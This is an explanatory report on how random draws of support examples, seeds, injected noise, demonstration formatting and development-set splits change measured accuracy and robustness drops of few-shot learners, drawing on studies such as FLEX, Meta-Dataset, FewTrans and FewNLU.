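# How benchmark noise and data splits change measured robustness of few-shot learners

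## What a few-shot robustness score measures

A few-shot learner is a machine-learning model that adapts to a new task from a handful of labelled examples, where a conventional model might need thousands. Its robustness is how well it keeps its accuracy when its inputs contain errors or come from a different source than its examples. Researchers usually measure this by testing the learner on clean data and then on noisy data, and subtracting the second accuracy from the first. The result depends partly on the learner and partly on which examples the researchers drew, how they chose the learner's settings, what errors they added and which test items they used.

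### Three learners for one task

In a small sentiment task, a learner must decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. A researcher adapts the learner with a *support set* of ten labelled sentences, five of each kind. One labelled example per class is a *shot*, so this is a 5-shot task. The learner then classifies the sentences in the *query set*, also called test items, without access to their labels.

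Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it a little further on the ten sentences, which adjusts its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output). Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, describe two ways to do this. The standard way puts a new classification layer with random starting values on top of the model. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, the language model they used, that layer adds 2,048 parameters, which is a lot to learn from ten sentences. The other way turns the task into filling in a blank, which needs no new parameters. The researcher adds "It was" and a blank after each review, and trains the model to prefer "great" in the blank after a positive review and "terrible" after a negative one.

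Another family of learner leaves the weights alone and compares each new item with class averages. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed the best-known version. A neural network *f* turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. The average position of a class is its *prototype*:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

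Here $S_k$ is the set of support examples with label *k*, so the positive prototype is the mean of five vectors. A new sentence gets the label of the nearest prototype. The network learns *f* beforehand by training on many small sampled tasks called *episodes*, each with its own classes, support set and query set. Researchers also test such learners on episodes. Snell and colleagues, who worked with images, averaged accuracy over 600 or 1,000 test episodes depending on the dataset, and the arithmetic is the same for sentences.

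For in-context learning, the researcher puts the ten labelled sentences into the prompt, the text that a language model receives as input, and adds the new review at the end. The model then continues the text with a label, without any training on the ten sentences or explicit averaging. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls the examples in the prompt *demonstrations*. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the paper compares the probability the model assigns to each one.

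The word "shot" is ambiguous. Gao and colleagues count examples per class, while Brown and colleagues count all the demonstrations in the prompt. Ten sentences, five for each of two classes, are a 5-shot task by the first count and a 10-shot task by the second. The rest of this report uses the per-class count.

### From ten sentences to a robustness drop

The researcher begins the evaluation by randomly picking five positive and five negative sentences from a larger pool of labelled reviews.

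The researcher next chooses settings, such as how fast and how long to train, or how to word the prompt. This requires a *development set* of labelled sentences that the learner has not adapted to. Gao and colleagues make it the same size as the support set, because a larger one would add labels that a few-shot learner is not supposed to have. In the sentiment task that means ten more sentences. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish *tuned* few-shot learning, where the researcher chooses settings on a large labelled set, from *true* few-shot learning, where the few examples must be used both to adapt the learner and to choose settings. They call few-shot learning *multi-distribution* when the evaluation draws on many other tasks, as training on episodes does.

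The learner then adapts to the support set. In fine-tuning, this step is also partly random, because the new layer starts from random values and the learner trains on the ten sentences in a random order. A *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines both.

Now the researcher tests the adapted learner on 200 clean reviews, and it labels 180 correctly, an accuracy of 90% (all the figures in this example are invented). The researcher then copies the reviews, swaps letters in some of the words, keeps the labels unchanged and tests again. This time the learner labels 156 correctly, or 78%. The *robustness drop* is clean accuracy minus noisy accuracy, here 12 percentage points. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) calls this difference the "robustness gap". Another measure, reported in *Beyond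 Clean Accuracy* (2026), is the share of clean accuracy lost, which in this example would be 12/90, or about 13%.

A drop of 12 points is a net figure. The typos may have changed 30 of the 200 reviews from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, a net loss of 24. A learner whose answers changed on only 24 reviews, all from right to wrong, would have the same 12-point drop.

The last step is to repeat the procedure with ten other sentences, a new seed and new typos. The second run might give 84% on clean reviews and 77% on noisy ones, a drop of 7 points for the same learner on the same test items. Gao and colleagues average clean accuracy over five random draws of support and development sets, and choose the settings separately for each draw. A robustness evaluation can average the drop in the same way.

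In this version of the test, the support set is clean and only the test reviews contain errors. A researcher could instead corrupt the support set, or corrupt both. These are different tests, because a learner that handles typos in a test review may still adapt badly when the ten sentences in its support set are full of them.

### Two meanings of "benchmark noise"

"Benchmark noise" can mean either errors in the data or random variation in the score from one run to the next. Some errors are in the data from the start. Others, called *injected noise*, are added by researchers to see how the learner responds.

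Errors in the data can affect the text or the labels. *Natural noise* consists of errors that people or devices actually make, such as "definately" in a posted review or a word that speech-recognition software misheard. *Synthetic noise* is generated by a rule, such as swapping two neighbouring letters inside a word, which turns "terrible" into "terrilbe". Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, used this rule and others that scramble a word's letters or replace one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural noise, they collected real errors from sources such as Wikipedia edit histories and essays by language learners, and substituted them into clean sentences.

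That procedure falls between natural and synthetic noise, because people really made the errors, but not in those sentences. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, call such errors *hybrid* and keep "natural" for misspellings in text as its writer left it. They also point out that the line between natural and synthetic is not sharp, since a person in a hurry could type almost anything that a rule produces. The distinction depends on how a dataset was made, so no one could tell from "terrilbe" alone which kind of error it was.

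*Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision* (2019) uses *label noise* to mean data carrying the wrong label. The support set contains label noise if an enthusiastic review is among the five negative examples, even if the review is spelt correctly. Wrong labels in the test set cause a different problem, because the researcher then marks a correct answer as an error.

*Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the data a learner adapts to and the data it is tested on. Suppose the ten examples come from film reviews and the test items come from reviews of kitchen appliances. Even if every sentence is well written and correctly labelled, "quiet" may be a complaint about a thriller but is praise for a dishwasher.

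A few-shot score varies randomly even on a dataset without errors, because another draw of examples or test items gives a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this variation into *prediction noise*, which arises when a model gives different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, which arises because the test contains one sample of questions when another would have been equally good. Total noise combines the two. "Data noise" in this sense does not refer to typos. A few-shot score also varies with the draw of the support set. Its *run-to-run variance* is its spread over repeated runs with a new seed, support set or noise draw.

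Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) make a related distinction between stability and robustness in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*. *Stability* concerns the effect of small random changes in the data and parameters, such as a new seed or a different order of examples. *Robustness* concerns the effect of larger or more systematic changes, such as distribution shift. A learner can have one without the other. If a learner's clean accuracy is 70% with one support set and 90% with the next, and typos lower it by only one point each time, the learner is robust to those typos but very unstable.

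### What a single number holds fixed

Perez and colleagues write a learner as a function of its training examples and of the random factors in training. Adding the test items and the noise gives the robustness drop as a function of five inputs:

$$\Delta(A, S, r, \nu, T) = \mathrm{acc}\big(A(S,r),\,T\big) - \mathrm{acc}\big(A(S,r),\,\nu(T)\big)$$

The term $A(S,r)$ is the adapted learner, acc is its accuracy on a set of items, and $\nu(T)$ is the noisy copy of the test items.

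| Input | In the sentiment task | Effect of a new draw |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, the learner | The model, its method of adaptation and the rule for choosing settings | A different learner, so a different question |
| *S*, the labelled examples | Ten support sentences, plus ten for development | Different adaptation, perhaps different settings |
| *r*, the seed | Starting values and order of training | A different adapted model from the same sentences |
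| *ν*, the noise draw | Which words get typos, and which typos | Different damage to the same reviews |
| *T*, the test items | 200 reviews | Easier or harder reviews |

The 12-point drop comes from a single run, with one learner, one draw of sentences, one seed, one set of typos and one set of reviews. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark result as one realisation of a random variable, like a single roll of a die.

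A published average fixes fewer of them, and a reader has to check which. A robustness study that follows the procedure of Gao and colleagues averages over *S* but keeps the standard test set *T*. Researchers often keep *ν* fixed as well. For example, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares training algorithms outside few-shot learning, uses the same typo-corrupted text for every algorithm. This makes the comparison fair but ties the result to one set of typos. Bouthillier and colleagues raise the same objection to fixed training and test sets in general. They accept that competing methods should be tested on the same examples, but researchers want to know about the wider population from which those examples came.

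Brown and colleagues draw new demonstrations at random for each test item's prompt, so an accuracy from 200 reviews depends on up to 200 different support sets rather than a single *S*. An evaluation that puts the same ten sentences in every prompt instead measures the accuracy that those ten sentences produce. Both numbers could appear in a table as "5-shot accuracy".

The formula has the same *S* and *r* on both sides of the minus sign, so the drop is a *paired comparison*, a comparison of two conditions (or two learners) on the same draws. Wang explains the advantage with exams. When two students take different exams, the better mark may only reflect easier questions, which giving them the same exam rules out. A researcher can accidentally lose the pairing by using different demonstrations in the prompt for the clean and noisy tests. The difference in accuracy then mixes the effect of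 the typos with the effect of the new demonstrations.

### Why few examples make the problem worse

These problems can affect any machine-learning benchmark, but they affect few-shot evaluation more because each example has so much weight. Replacing one positive sentence changes a fifth of the positive examples in a 5-shot task, but only one in 5,000 in a training set with 5,000 positive sentences.

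For a learner that compares items with class averages, the effect follows directly from the definition of the prototype. If a sentence $x'$ takes the place of $x$ among *n* examples, the prototype moves by

$$\frac{f(x') - f(x)}{n}$$

With *n* = 5, the prototype moves a fifth of the distance between the two sentences, which can change the predicted class of reviews near the boundary. With *n* = 5,000, it moves a thousandth as far. Fine-tuning has no prototype, but its training objective is usually an average over the examples, so each of the ten sentences contributes a tenth of it at the start of training. In-context learning has no such formula. The model processes all the demonstrations together, in a particular order, and ten sentences can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders.

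A wrong label has the same outsized weight. One mislabelled sentence makes a fifth of a 5-shot class wrong, the same share as a thousand wrong labels in a class of 5,000.

The development set is just as small. If it has ten sentences, accuracy moves in steps of ten percentage points, and one sentence can change which learning rate or prompt wording scores best. A different ten sentences could therefore lead the researcher to adapt and test a different learner, even before any typos are added to the test data.

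With 20,000 test reviews instead of 200, the researcher would know very precisely how much typos lower the accuracy of this particular adapted learner, but still not how much they would lower it after another draw of ten sentences. The only way to find that out is to draw another ten, adapt the learner to them and test it again.

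## Drawing the training examples and tasks

A different draw of labelled examples can change a few-shot score by 30 percentage points. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They fine-tuned DINOv2-small, an image model pretrained on 142 million pictures, on small tasks drawn at random from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. With one labelled image per class, the 95% interval for accuracy on a single task ran from below 50% to above 80%, although only the draw differed between tasks. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier studies often tested on one or three tasks and gave no error bars. With a spread this wide, a new random seed could reverse the ranking of two models.

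The choice of examples also affected few-shot learners that predate today's models. Pecher and colleagues cite research on meta-learning (training on episodes, as prototypical networks do) in which the gap between the best and worst sets of adaptation examples reached 90%.

Text shows the same pattern. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model on small tasks from a dataset of HuffPost news. Its accuracy averaged 65.9% with one example per class, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points. With five examples, the average rose to 77.1% and the standard deviation fell to 6.0 points. Each task also had its own selection of classes, so the support set does not account for all of that spread.

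### Fixed or random support sets

The simplest protocol gives every learner the same support set. Anyone can reproduce the result, and no learner gets easier examples than another, but the score still depends on a single draw. FewGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, uses this protocol. It has 32 training examples and one test episode per task, according to Bragg and colleagues. Researchers who use FewGLUE usually report a standard deviation, but it cannot include variation from the choice of examples because the support set never changes.

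Drawing a new support set for each run solves that problem, but two research groups that draw their own sets can no longer make a paired comparison. Researchers can avoid this by drawing many sets at random once and giving the same ones to every learner. Bragg and colleagues distribute their episodes with software that checks that each user has identical copies. Luo and colleagues fix the random seed so that every method is tested on the same tasks in the same order.

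### Classes and shots

Early image benchmarks also gave every task the same number of classes and the same number of examples per class. In *Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) vary both. To build a task, they pick one of ten image datasets at random and draw 5 to 50 classes from it, with a lower maximum if the dataset has fewer than 50. For the query set, they take the same number of images from each class, up to ten.

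The support set is drawn last, with a random total size of at most 500 images. Every class gets at least one image, and the rest go mostly to the classes that are common in the dataset, with some random variation. The resulting task is unbalanced, so one class may have a single example and another dozens. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a tree of categories, the sampling procedure also uses the tree to choose classes, so a task may involve distinguishing between breeds of dog or between much broader categories.

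The number of examples per class can affect which learner scores highest. Triantafillou and colleagues found that prototypical networks were among the best with very few examples but soon stopped improving as more were added. A fine-tuning baseline started lower but gained more from additional examples. Prototypical networks could therefore beat the baseline on a benchmark with one example per class and lose to it on one with 20, even if both evaluations were run correctly.

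Class imbalance makes the classes with fewer examples more fragile. Replacing the only example of a class moves its prototype five times as far as the same replacement would in a class of five. The query set in Meta-Dataset is balanced, so mistakes on the one-example class count as much as mistakes on any other.

Bragg and colleagues brought varying, unbalanced tasks to language with FLEX. Each class gets its own random number of examples, from one to five. In tasks that test new classes, the number of classes varies from five to ten. The upper limit is set so that in-context learners can fit all the examples into one prompt. Bragg and colleagues also test each learner with no examples, which shows how much of the score comes from the support set. Before any training on other tasks, their own model averaged 56.5% without examples and 69.3% with them.

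Luo and colleagues borrowed most of Meta-Dataset's procedure for their benchmark, FewTrans, but objected that Meta-Dataset's tasks often have 20 or more examples per class, so FewTrans allows at most ten. Each task has 2 to 15 classes, which are again unbalanced.

The same model can score much higher or lower when the task design changes. DINOv2-small averaged about 71% on 1-shot EuroSAT tasks and 87% on FewTrans tasks from the same dataset. In both cases, Luo and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over a range of settings. The FewTrans tasks were easier because they could include up to ten examples per class and used only six of EuroSAT's ten classes.

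### Keeping training classes apart from test classes

Benchmarks for few-shot learners divide the classes, as well as the examples, between training and testing. If a prototypical network trained on episodes that included the test classes, a high score might reflect what it learned from hundreds of earlier examples more than how well it uses the five in the support set.

Triantafillou and colleagues assign roughly 70% of the classes to training, 15% to model selection and 15% to testing. In ImageNet, they reserve every class under "carnivore" for model selection and every class under "device" for testing. Unlike a random split, this one cannot put one breed of dog in training and a similar breed in the test. They also keep two datasets, Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, out of training.

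The results show that accuracy on new classes can depend on whether the model has trained on the same kind of image. A prototypical network trained only on ImageNet scored 60.0% on handwritten characters from Omniglot, and 79.6% when the training tasks also included other Omniglot alphabets. The test alphabets were new to it in both cases. On Traffic Signs, which neither training set contained, its accuracy hardly changed (47.1% and 46.5%).

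The ranking of methods can also reverse depending on whether researchers hold out some classes from the training dataset or an entire dataset. Among learners trained only on ImageNet, the prototypical network beat the fine-tuning baseline on new ImageNet classes, 50.5% to 45.8%, but lost to it on Traffic Signs, 47.1% to 66.8%.

FLEX separates these cases. *Class transfer* tests new classes from a dataset used in training. *Domain transfer* keeps the type of task but changes the source of the text, such as from one sentiment dataset to another. *Task transfer* changes the task itself. Bragg and colleagues compared their model with and without practice on other tasks. Practice added 4.3 points in class transfer, 14.4 in domain transfer and 8.1 in task transfer, differences that a single average would hide.

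FewTrans divides each dataset's classes into *base* and *novel* groups, in a ratio of about four to one. It adapts and tests most learners on base classes. Models such as CLIP, which match images to written class names, can also adapt to base classes and then classify images from novel classes without any labelled examples of them. This second test measures whether adaptation to some classes carries over to others.

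A class split controls only the training that researchers do themselves. A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably already seen aircraft and flowers, whichever group a benchmark puts them in.

### How many tasks to test

With a fixed computing budget, a researcher can test many support sets on a few items each or a few support sets on many items. Studies published before FLEX used anywhere from one to 1,000 test episodes per dataset. Bragg and colleagues used a simulation to choose the number for FLEX.

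They first timed their own model. Each new episode took about 95 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), because the model had to train again, while an extra test item took less than a second. From these times, they listed the combinations of episodes and test items that fit each budget of GPU time. They then ran 1,000 simulated evaluations for each combination. In each one, they assumed a true accuracy, generated predictions, computed a 95% confidence interval and checked whether it contained that accuracy. They repeated this for true accuracies from 30% to 95%.

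A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The simulated intervals came within one point of that target only with more than 60 episodes, whatever the budget. The smallest budget that achieved this was 36 GPU-hours. Raising the budget to 48 hours narrowed the interval by 13%, and the next three increases narrowed it by only 9%, 7% and 5%. Bragg and colleagues stopped at 48 hours, where the best combination was 90 episodes with about 470 test items each. Each dataset has its own 90 episodes, with a separate 90 for the tests without examples.

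Bragg and colleagues' figure of 90 episodes depends on how much compute their model took to train. A learner that adapts in a fraction of a second could be tested on many more episodes, so they treat 90 as a lower bound. They also warn, in a point that applies more widely, that using only 1, 5 or 10 episodes, as was common in earlier work, can give inaccurate and very wide confidence intervals.

Luo and colleagues use 600 tasks per dataset, the same number as Meta-Dataset. On EuroSAT, DINOv2-small reaches an accuracy of 87.0% ± 0.9 points over these tasks, which implies a standard deviation between tasks of about 11 points. With the same spread but only three tasks, the uncertainty would be at least ±13 points. Running 600 tasks takes several hours to several days on one GPU, depending on the model and method.

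The table sets these protocols beside LM-BFF, the fine-tuning method that Gao and colleagues tested on five random draws.

| Protocol | Labelled examples in a task | Tasks per dataset | Usual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Dataset | At least 1 per class, at most 500 in all, unbalanced | 600 | Mean, confidence interval, average rank over datasets |
| FewGLUE | 32 in all | 1 | Mean, standard deviation |
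| LM-BFF | 16 per class, plus 16 for development | 5 | Mean, standard deviation |
| FLEX | 1 to 5 per class, unbalanced; also none | 90 | Mean, confidence interval, standard deviation, individual results |
| FewTrans | At most 10 per class, unbalanced | 600 | Mean, 95% confidence interval |

The standard deviations in the last column measure variation across five different sets of examples for LM-BFF, but across repeated runs on one set for FewGLUE.

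### Choosing, ordering and formatting demonstrations

In-context learning also requires the researcher to choose an order for the demonstrations and a character to separate them, such as a new line or a comma. Few researchers draw the format at random. Most pick one and keep it, which amounts to a single draw from the formats they could have used.

Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that GPT-3's accuracy could change by tens of percentage points when only the order of the demonstrations changed. In 2022, Lu and colleagues reported that reordering the same examples could move a model from near random guessing to close to the best published results. An order that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied formatting details such as spacing, capital letters and separators. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites their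 largest difference between formats as 76 accuracy points, for LLaMA-2-13B in tests with demonstrations.

These are extreme cases, and they come from models that are now several generations old. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured typical variation in newer models. They tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, with two examples per class for classification tasks. They arranged each set in ten orders, which gave 100 prompts, and tested every prompt on the same 500 items.

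Li and colleagues measured the effects of example choice and example order separately. For order, they took the standard deviation of accuracy over ten arrangements of each set of examples, then averaged over sets. For choice, they kept the arrangement fixed and compared sets. The average standard deviation was 1.97 points for order and 2.25 points for choice. The effect of choice was 9% larger than that of order in classification and 46% larger in tasks where the model wrote out an answer, such as mathematics problems. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than choice.

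A standard deviation of two points is far smaller than the earlier swings, but the figures are not directly comparable because Lu and colleagues emphasised the best and worst orders, while Li and colleagues report the average spread. With ten draws from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a standard deviation of two points puts the best and worst draws about six points apart, which is enough to decide many comparisons between learners.

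Li and colleagues found good demonstration orders by testing up to 128 orders on labelled development data. The search needed about 250 development examples to work well, many times the number of demonstrations. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects from changing only the separator, the character between demonstrations. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could rank any of the models first by choosing the separator.

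GPT-4o had the widest gap, scoring 78.6% with "@" between the demonstrations and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, much closer to the best score than the worst, so most separators did little harm and a few lowered the score sharply. Su and colleagues recommend a new line as a good default, and a researcher who uses one is unlikely to see the worst case. They also found that telling the model which separator to expect made it less sensitive to the choice and raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

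It is uncertain whether larger models solve the problem. Li and colleagues found somewhat less variation in larger models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity decreases systematically with size within model series, and that it decreases greatly when a prompt contains one demonstration instead of none. Su and colleagues found no such improvement with size for separators. On a test of common-sense questions, the gap was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. These studies varied different parts of the prompt and measured sensitivity differently, so all their findings may be correct for what they tested.

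The best evidence that strong models have become stable comes from law-school admission questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three versions of a prompt: no special instruction, an instruction to act as an expert, and a strict answer format. On 1,037 questions, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 differed by no more than two points between any two prompts. However, frontier models scored between 97% and 99%, which leaves little room for variation, and the experiment did not vary demonstrations. Li and colleagues left the full-size GPT-5 and the Claude models out of their tests because of the cost. The evidence on demonstrations therefore comes mostly from small and medium-sized models, and it would be premature to assume that changing the demonstrations does not affect the largest ones.

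A model's average score can also stay stable across phrasings while its answers to individual items change. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested several phrasings of the same instructions on four models and measured the sources of variation in their results on individual test items. On average, 54% of the variation came from the particular combination of phrasing and item. The same phrasing usually helped on some items and hurt on others, and these changes can largely cancel in the average.

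### How a lucky draw changes the robustness drop

All of these experiments varied the examples or the prompt and measured ordinary accuracy. In a robustness evaluation, a lucky support set can raise the clean accuracy, the noisy accuracy or both.

In the sentiment task from the previous section, the learner scored 90% on clean reviews and 78% on reviews with typos, a drop of 12 points. Suppose another ten sentences all contain plain words such as "great" and "terrible". The learner may come to rely on those words and score 94% on clean reviews, but still only 78% when typos damage them. The drop grows to 16 points. Suppose a third set happens to contain several misspelt sentences, and the learner scores 90% and 83%. The drop shrinks to 7 points. A fourth set might simply be clearer and raise both scores by four points, which leaves the drop at 12. (These figures are invented, like those in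 the original example.)

How much the drop varies over support sets depends on whether the two accuracies rise and fall together. If *C* is clean accuracy and *N* is noisy accuracy for the same support set, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(C-N) = \mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(N) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,N)$$

The last term, the covariance, is large when support sets that help on clean items also help on noisy ones. If both accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points and their correlation is 0.9, the drop has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the drop's standard deviation is 10 points, the same as each accuracy's. We therefore cannot tell from the 30-point range on EuroSAT how much a robustness drop would vary there.

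An unlucky draw can even make a learner look robust, because low accuracy has less room to fall. If ten poor training sentences leave it at 56% on a balanced two-class task, it can lose only six points before it does no better than guessing. GPT-4o's MMLU results with different separators between demonstrations show the same limit. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. With "?" as the separator, typos could lower GPT-4o's accuracy by only about eight points before it reached that level, compared with more than 53 points with "@".

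The number of classes has a similar effect. Random guessing is 50% accurate on a two-class task but less than 7% accurate on a 15-class task, and FewTrans includes both. The average drop in accuracy therefore depends partly on how many tasks have few classes, which is another reason to compare learners on the same tasks.

The drop can depend on the prompt even when the clean and noisy tests use the same one. Sadrieh found that different phrasings fail on different items, so typos may also cause errors on different reviews under each phrasing. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of typos in general has to repeat the paired test with several prompts.

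## Dividing scarce labels between training and model selection

A label in the development set cannot also be used for training, and a few-shot learner has few labels to divide. Many early studies avoided this trade-off by choosing settings on a large development set. Perez and colleagues argue that this is no longer few-shot learning. A researcher with 32 training examples and 1,000 development examples could train on nearly all 1,032, so the few-shot model should be compared fairly with an ordinary supervised model that uses the same 1,032 labels. Readers can easily overlook the extra labels behind a published score. CLIP is known for classifying ImageNet photographs without any labelled examples, but Perez and colleagues noticed in its public code that the developers had tuned its prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. The developers credited the prompt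 tuning alone with a 5% gain in accuracy.

### Choosing settings with 32 labels

Perez and colleagues measured how much these extra labels matter by testing ADAPET without them. ADAPET was then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, the benchmark that supplies FewGLUE's eight tasks. It fine-tunes a language model called ALBERT to judge whether each possible label is correct and to fill in masked words. Its developers had used validation examples to decide when to stop training and what share of the words to mask. Perez and colleagues considered four options for each setting, or 16 combinations, and chose among them using only the 32 training examples. They repeated this with four different sets of 32 examples.

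They tried two methods of selection. *Cross-validation* divides the examples into equal parts called folds, here eight folds of four. The learner trains on seven folds and predicts the eighth, and this repeats until every fold has had its turn. *Minimum description length* (MDL) takes the folds in order, and the learner predicts each one after training only on those before it. The name comes from data compression, because a learner that predicts the next labels well needs fewer bits to record them. If $F_k$ is fold *k* and *L* is the prediction error, the two scores are

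$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(A(F_{\neg k}),\,F_k\big) \qquad \mathrm{MDL} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(A(F_{1:k-1}),\,F_k\big)$$

where $F_{\neg k}$ means every fold except *k*. The researcher picks the settings with the lowest score and then trains on all 32 examples.

ADAPET scored 2 to 10% lower across the eight tasks with settings selected this way than with the best settings in hindsight. The best settings averaged 77.2, while those chosen by MDL averaged 73.4 and those chosen by cross-validation 73.0. Neither method beat random selection, which would have averaged 73.9.

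The 77.2 figure is somewhat inflated, since Perez and colleagues chose the best combination and scored it on the same validation data. Part of the four-point gap is due to chance and would disappear on new data. The more worrying comparison, with random settings, does not have this problem.

With true few-shot selection, ADAPET also fell behind PET and iPET, two older methods it had beaten in the published results. Perez and colleagues describe ADAPET's published lead as a false appearance of progress. The comparison is slightly unfair to ADAPET, however, because PET and iPET kept their published scores, and Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed such elaborate methods without looking at validation results.

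Choosing prompts for in-context learning was no easier. Perez and colleagues gave each of nine language models, up to the largest GPT-3, five examples of factual questions and about a dozen candidate prompts per type of question. Cross-validation and MDL selected prompts that were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones. For most model sizes, cross-validation's choice beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 did not consistently help. These models date from 2019 and 2020, and a poor choice may matter less with newer models if their accuracy varies less from prompt to prompt.

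A preliminary analysis by Perez and colleagues suggests that choosing better-than-average settings takes several thousand examples. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose two settings have true accuracies of 80% and 78%. For the two-point difference to be twice its standard error, each setting needs about 3,300 examples if they are scored on separate sets. If both are scored on the same examples, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, about 1,000 are still needed. With 32 examples, the two-point difference is less than one correct answer.

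### Six ways to divide 64 labels

A researcher could skip selection and reuse the settings from an earlier paper. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tested this with PET, which, much like LM-BFF, turns each task into filling in a blank. PET's developers had published settings for the language model ALBERT. With those settings and a different model, DeBERTa, PET averaged 67.4% over five prompts on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With settings that Zheng and colleagues found by hand, it averaged 70.4%. The published settings may also depend on extra labels, because researchers often choose such defaults after seeing earlier test results.

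Zheng and colleagues therefore built an evaluation procedure that includes the selection:

1. Divide the labelled pool into a training part and a development part, and do this *K* times.
2. For each combination of settings, train on each training part, score the result on the matching development part and average the *K* scores.
3. Keep the combination with the highest average.
4. To compare methods, test the *K* models that already exist for that combination and report their mean and standard deviation. To get the best possible model for practical use, train again on the whole pool with several random seeds.

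The first step leaves open how to divide the pool. Zheng and colleagues compared six strategies on seven of the SuperGLUE tasks, using PET with DeBERTa, 64 labelled examples and four runs:

- Cross-validation uses four folds of 16, each of which serves once as the development set.
- Their version of MDL always trains on one half of the pool. It divides the other half into four folds and adds them to the training data one at a time, after using each for development.
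- *Bagging* draws the training examples with replacement, so some appear more than once, and uses the examples it never drew for development.
- *Random sampling* draws the training set and the development set separately from the same pool, so the two can overlap.
- *Model-informed splitting* uses a language model to sort the examples into two dissimilar clusters, one for training and one for development.
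- *Multi-Splits*, which Zheng and colleagues propose, shuffles the pool and cuts it in half, with a new shuffle for each run.

They judged each strategy mainly by the test score of the settings it selects and by the rank correlation between development and test scores over all the settings in the search. The correlation is 1 if the development set ranks the settings in exactly the same order as the test set, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

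| Strategy | Training labels per run | Development labels per run | Average test score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 32 | 32 | 79.00 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation | 48 | 16 | 78.72 | 0.44 |
| Bagging | 32 draws, about 25 distinct | about 39 | 77.62 | 0.67 |
| MDL | 32 to 56 | 8 | 77.00 | 0.37 |
| Random sampling | 32 | 32, about half also in training | 76.89 | 0.61 |
| Model-informed | depends on the clusters | depends on the clusters | 75.44 | 0.57 |

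The sizes in the table are based on a pool of 64. In their discussion, Zheng and colleagues give larger training sizes, 128 for Multi-Splits and 192 for cross-validation, because they are totals over the four runs, as a footnote explains.

Multi-Splits has the highest average test score, but it leads cross-validation by only 0.28 points. On individual tasks, the standard deviation across its four runs ranges from 0.8 to 4.9 points. If the runs and tasks were independent, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, more than twice the lead. Cross-validation also scored higher on three of the seven tasks, including COPA, a test of causal reasoning, where it led by more than three points. The main reason to prefer Multi-Splits is therefore its correlation, not its test score.

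Even that advantage may come more from the size of the development set than from the shuffling. The three strategies that hold out about half the pool have the three highest correlations, and MDL, with only eight development labels per run, has the lowest. Two-fold cross-validation would also hold out half. Zheng and colleagues tried different numbers of runs on three tasks. They point out that with Multi-Splits, a researcher can add runs to reduce the variance without changing the size of the splits, whereas adding folds to cross-validation shrinks the development sets.

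The test scores also mix two effects, since a strategy can score well because it chose good settings or because it left more labels for training. When the procedure is used to compare methods, the tested models have trained only on their own part of the pool, which is 48 labels for cross-validation and 32 for Multi-Splits. Cross-validation trained on more labels and still did no better, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that poor selection limits few-shot accuracy more than a shortage of training data does. Retraining on all 64 labels with each strategy's chosen settings would separate the two effects.

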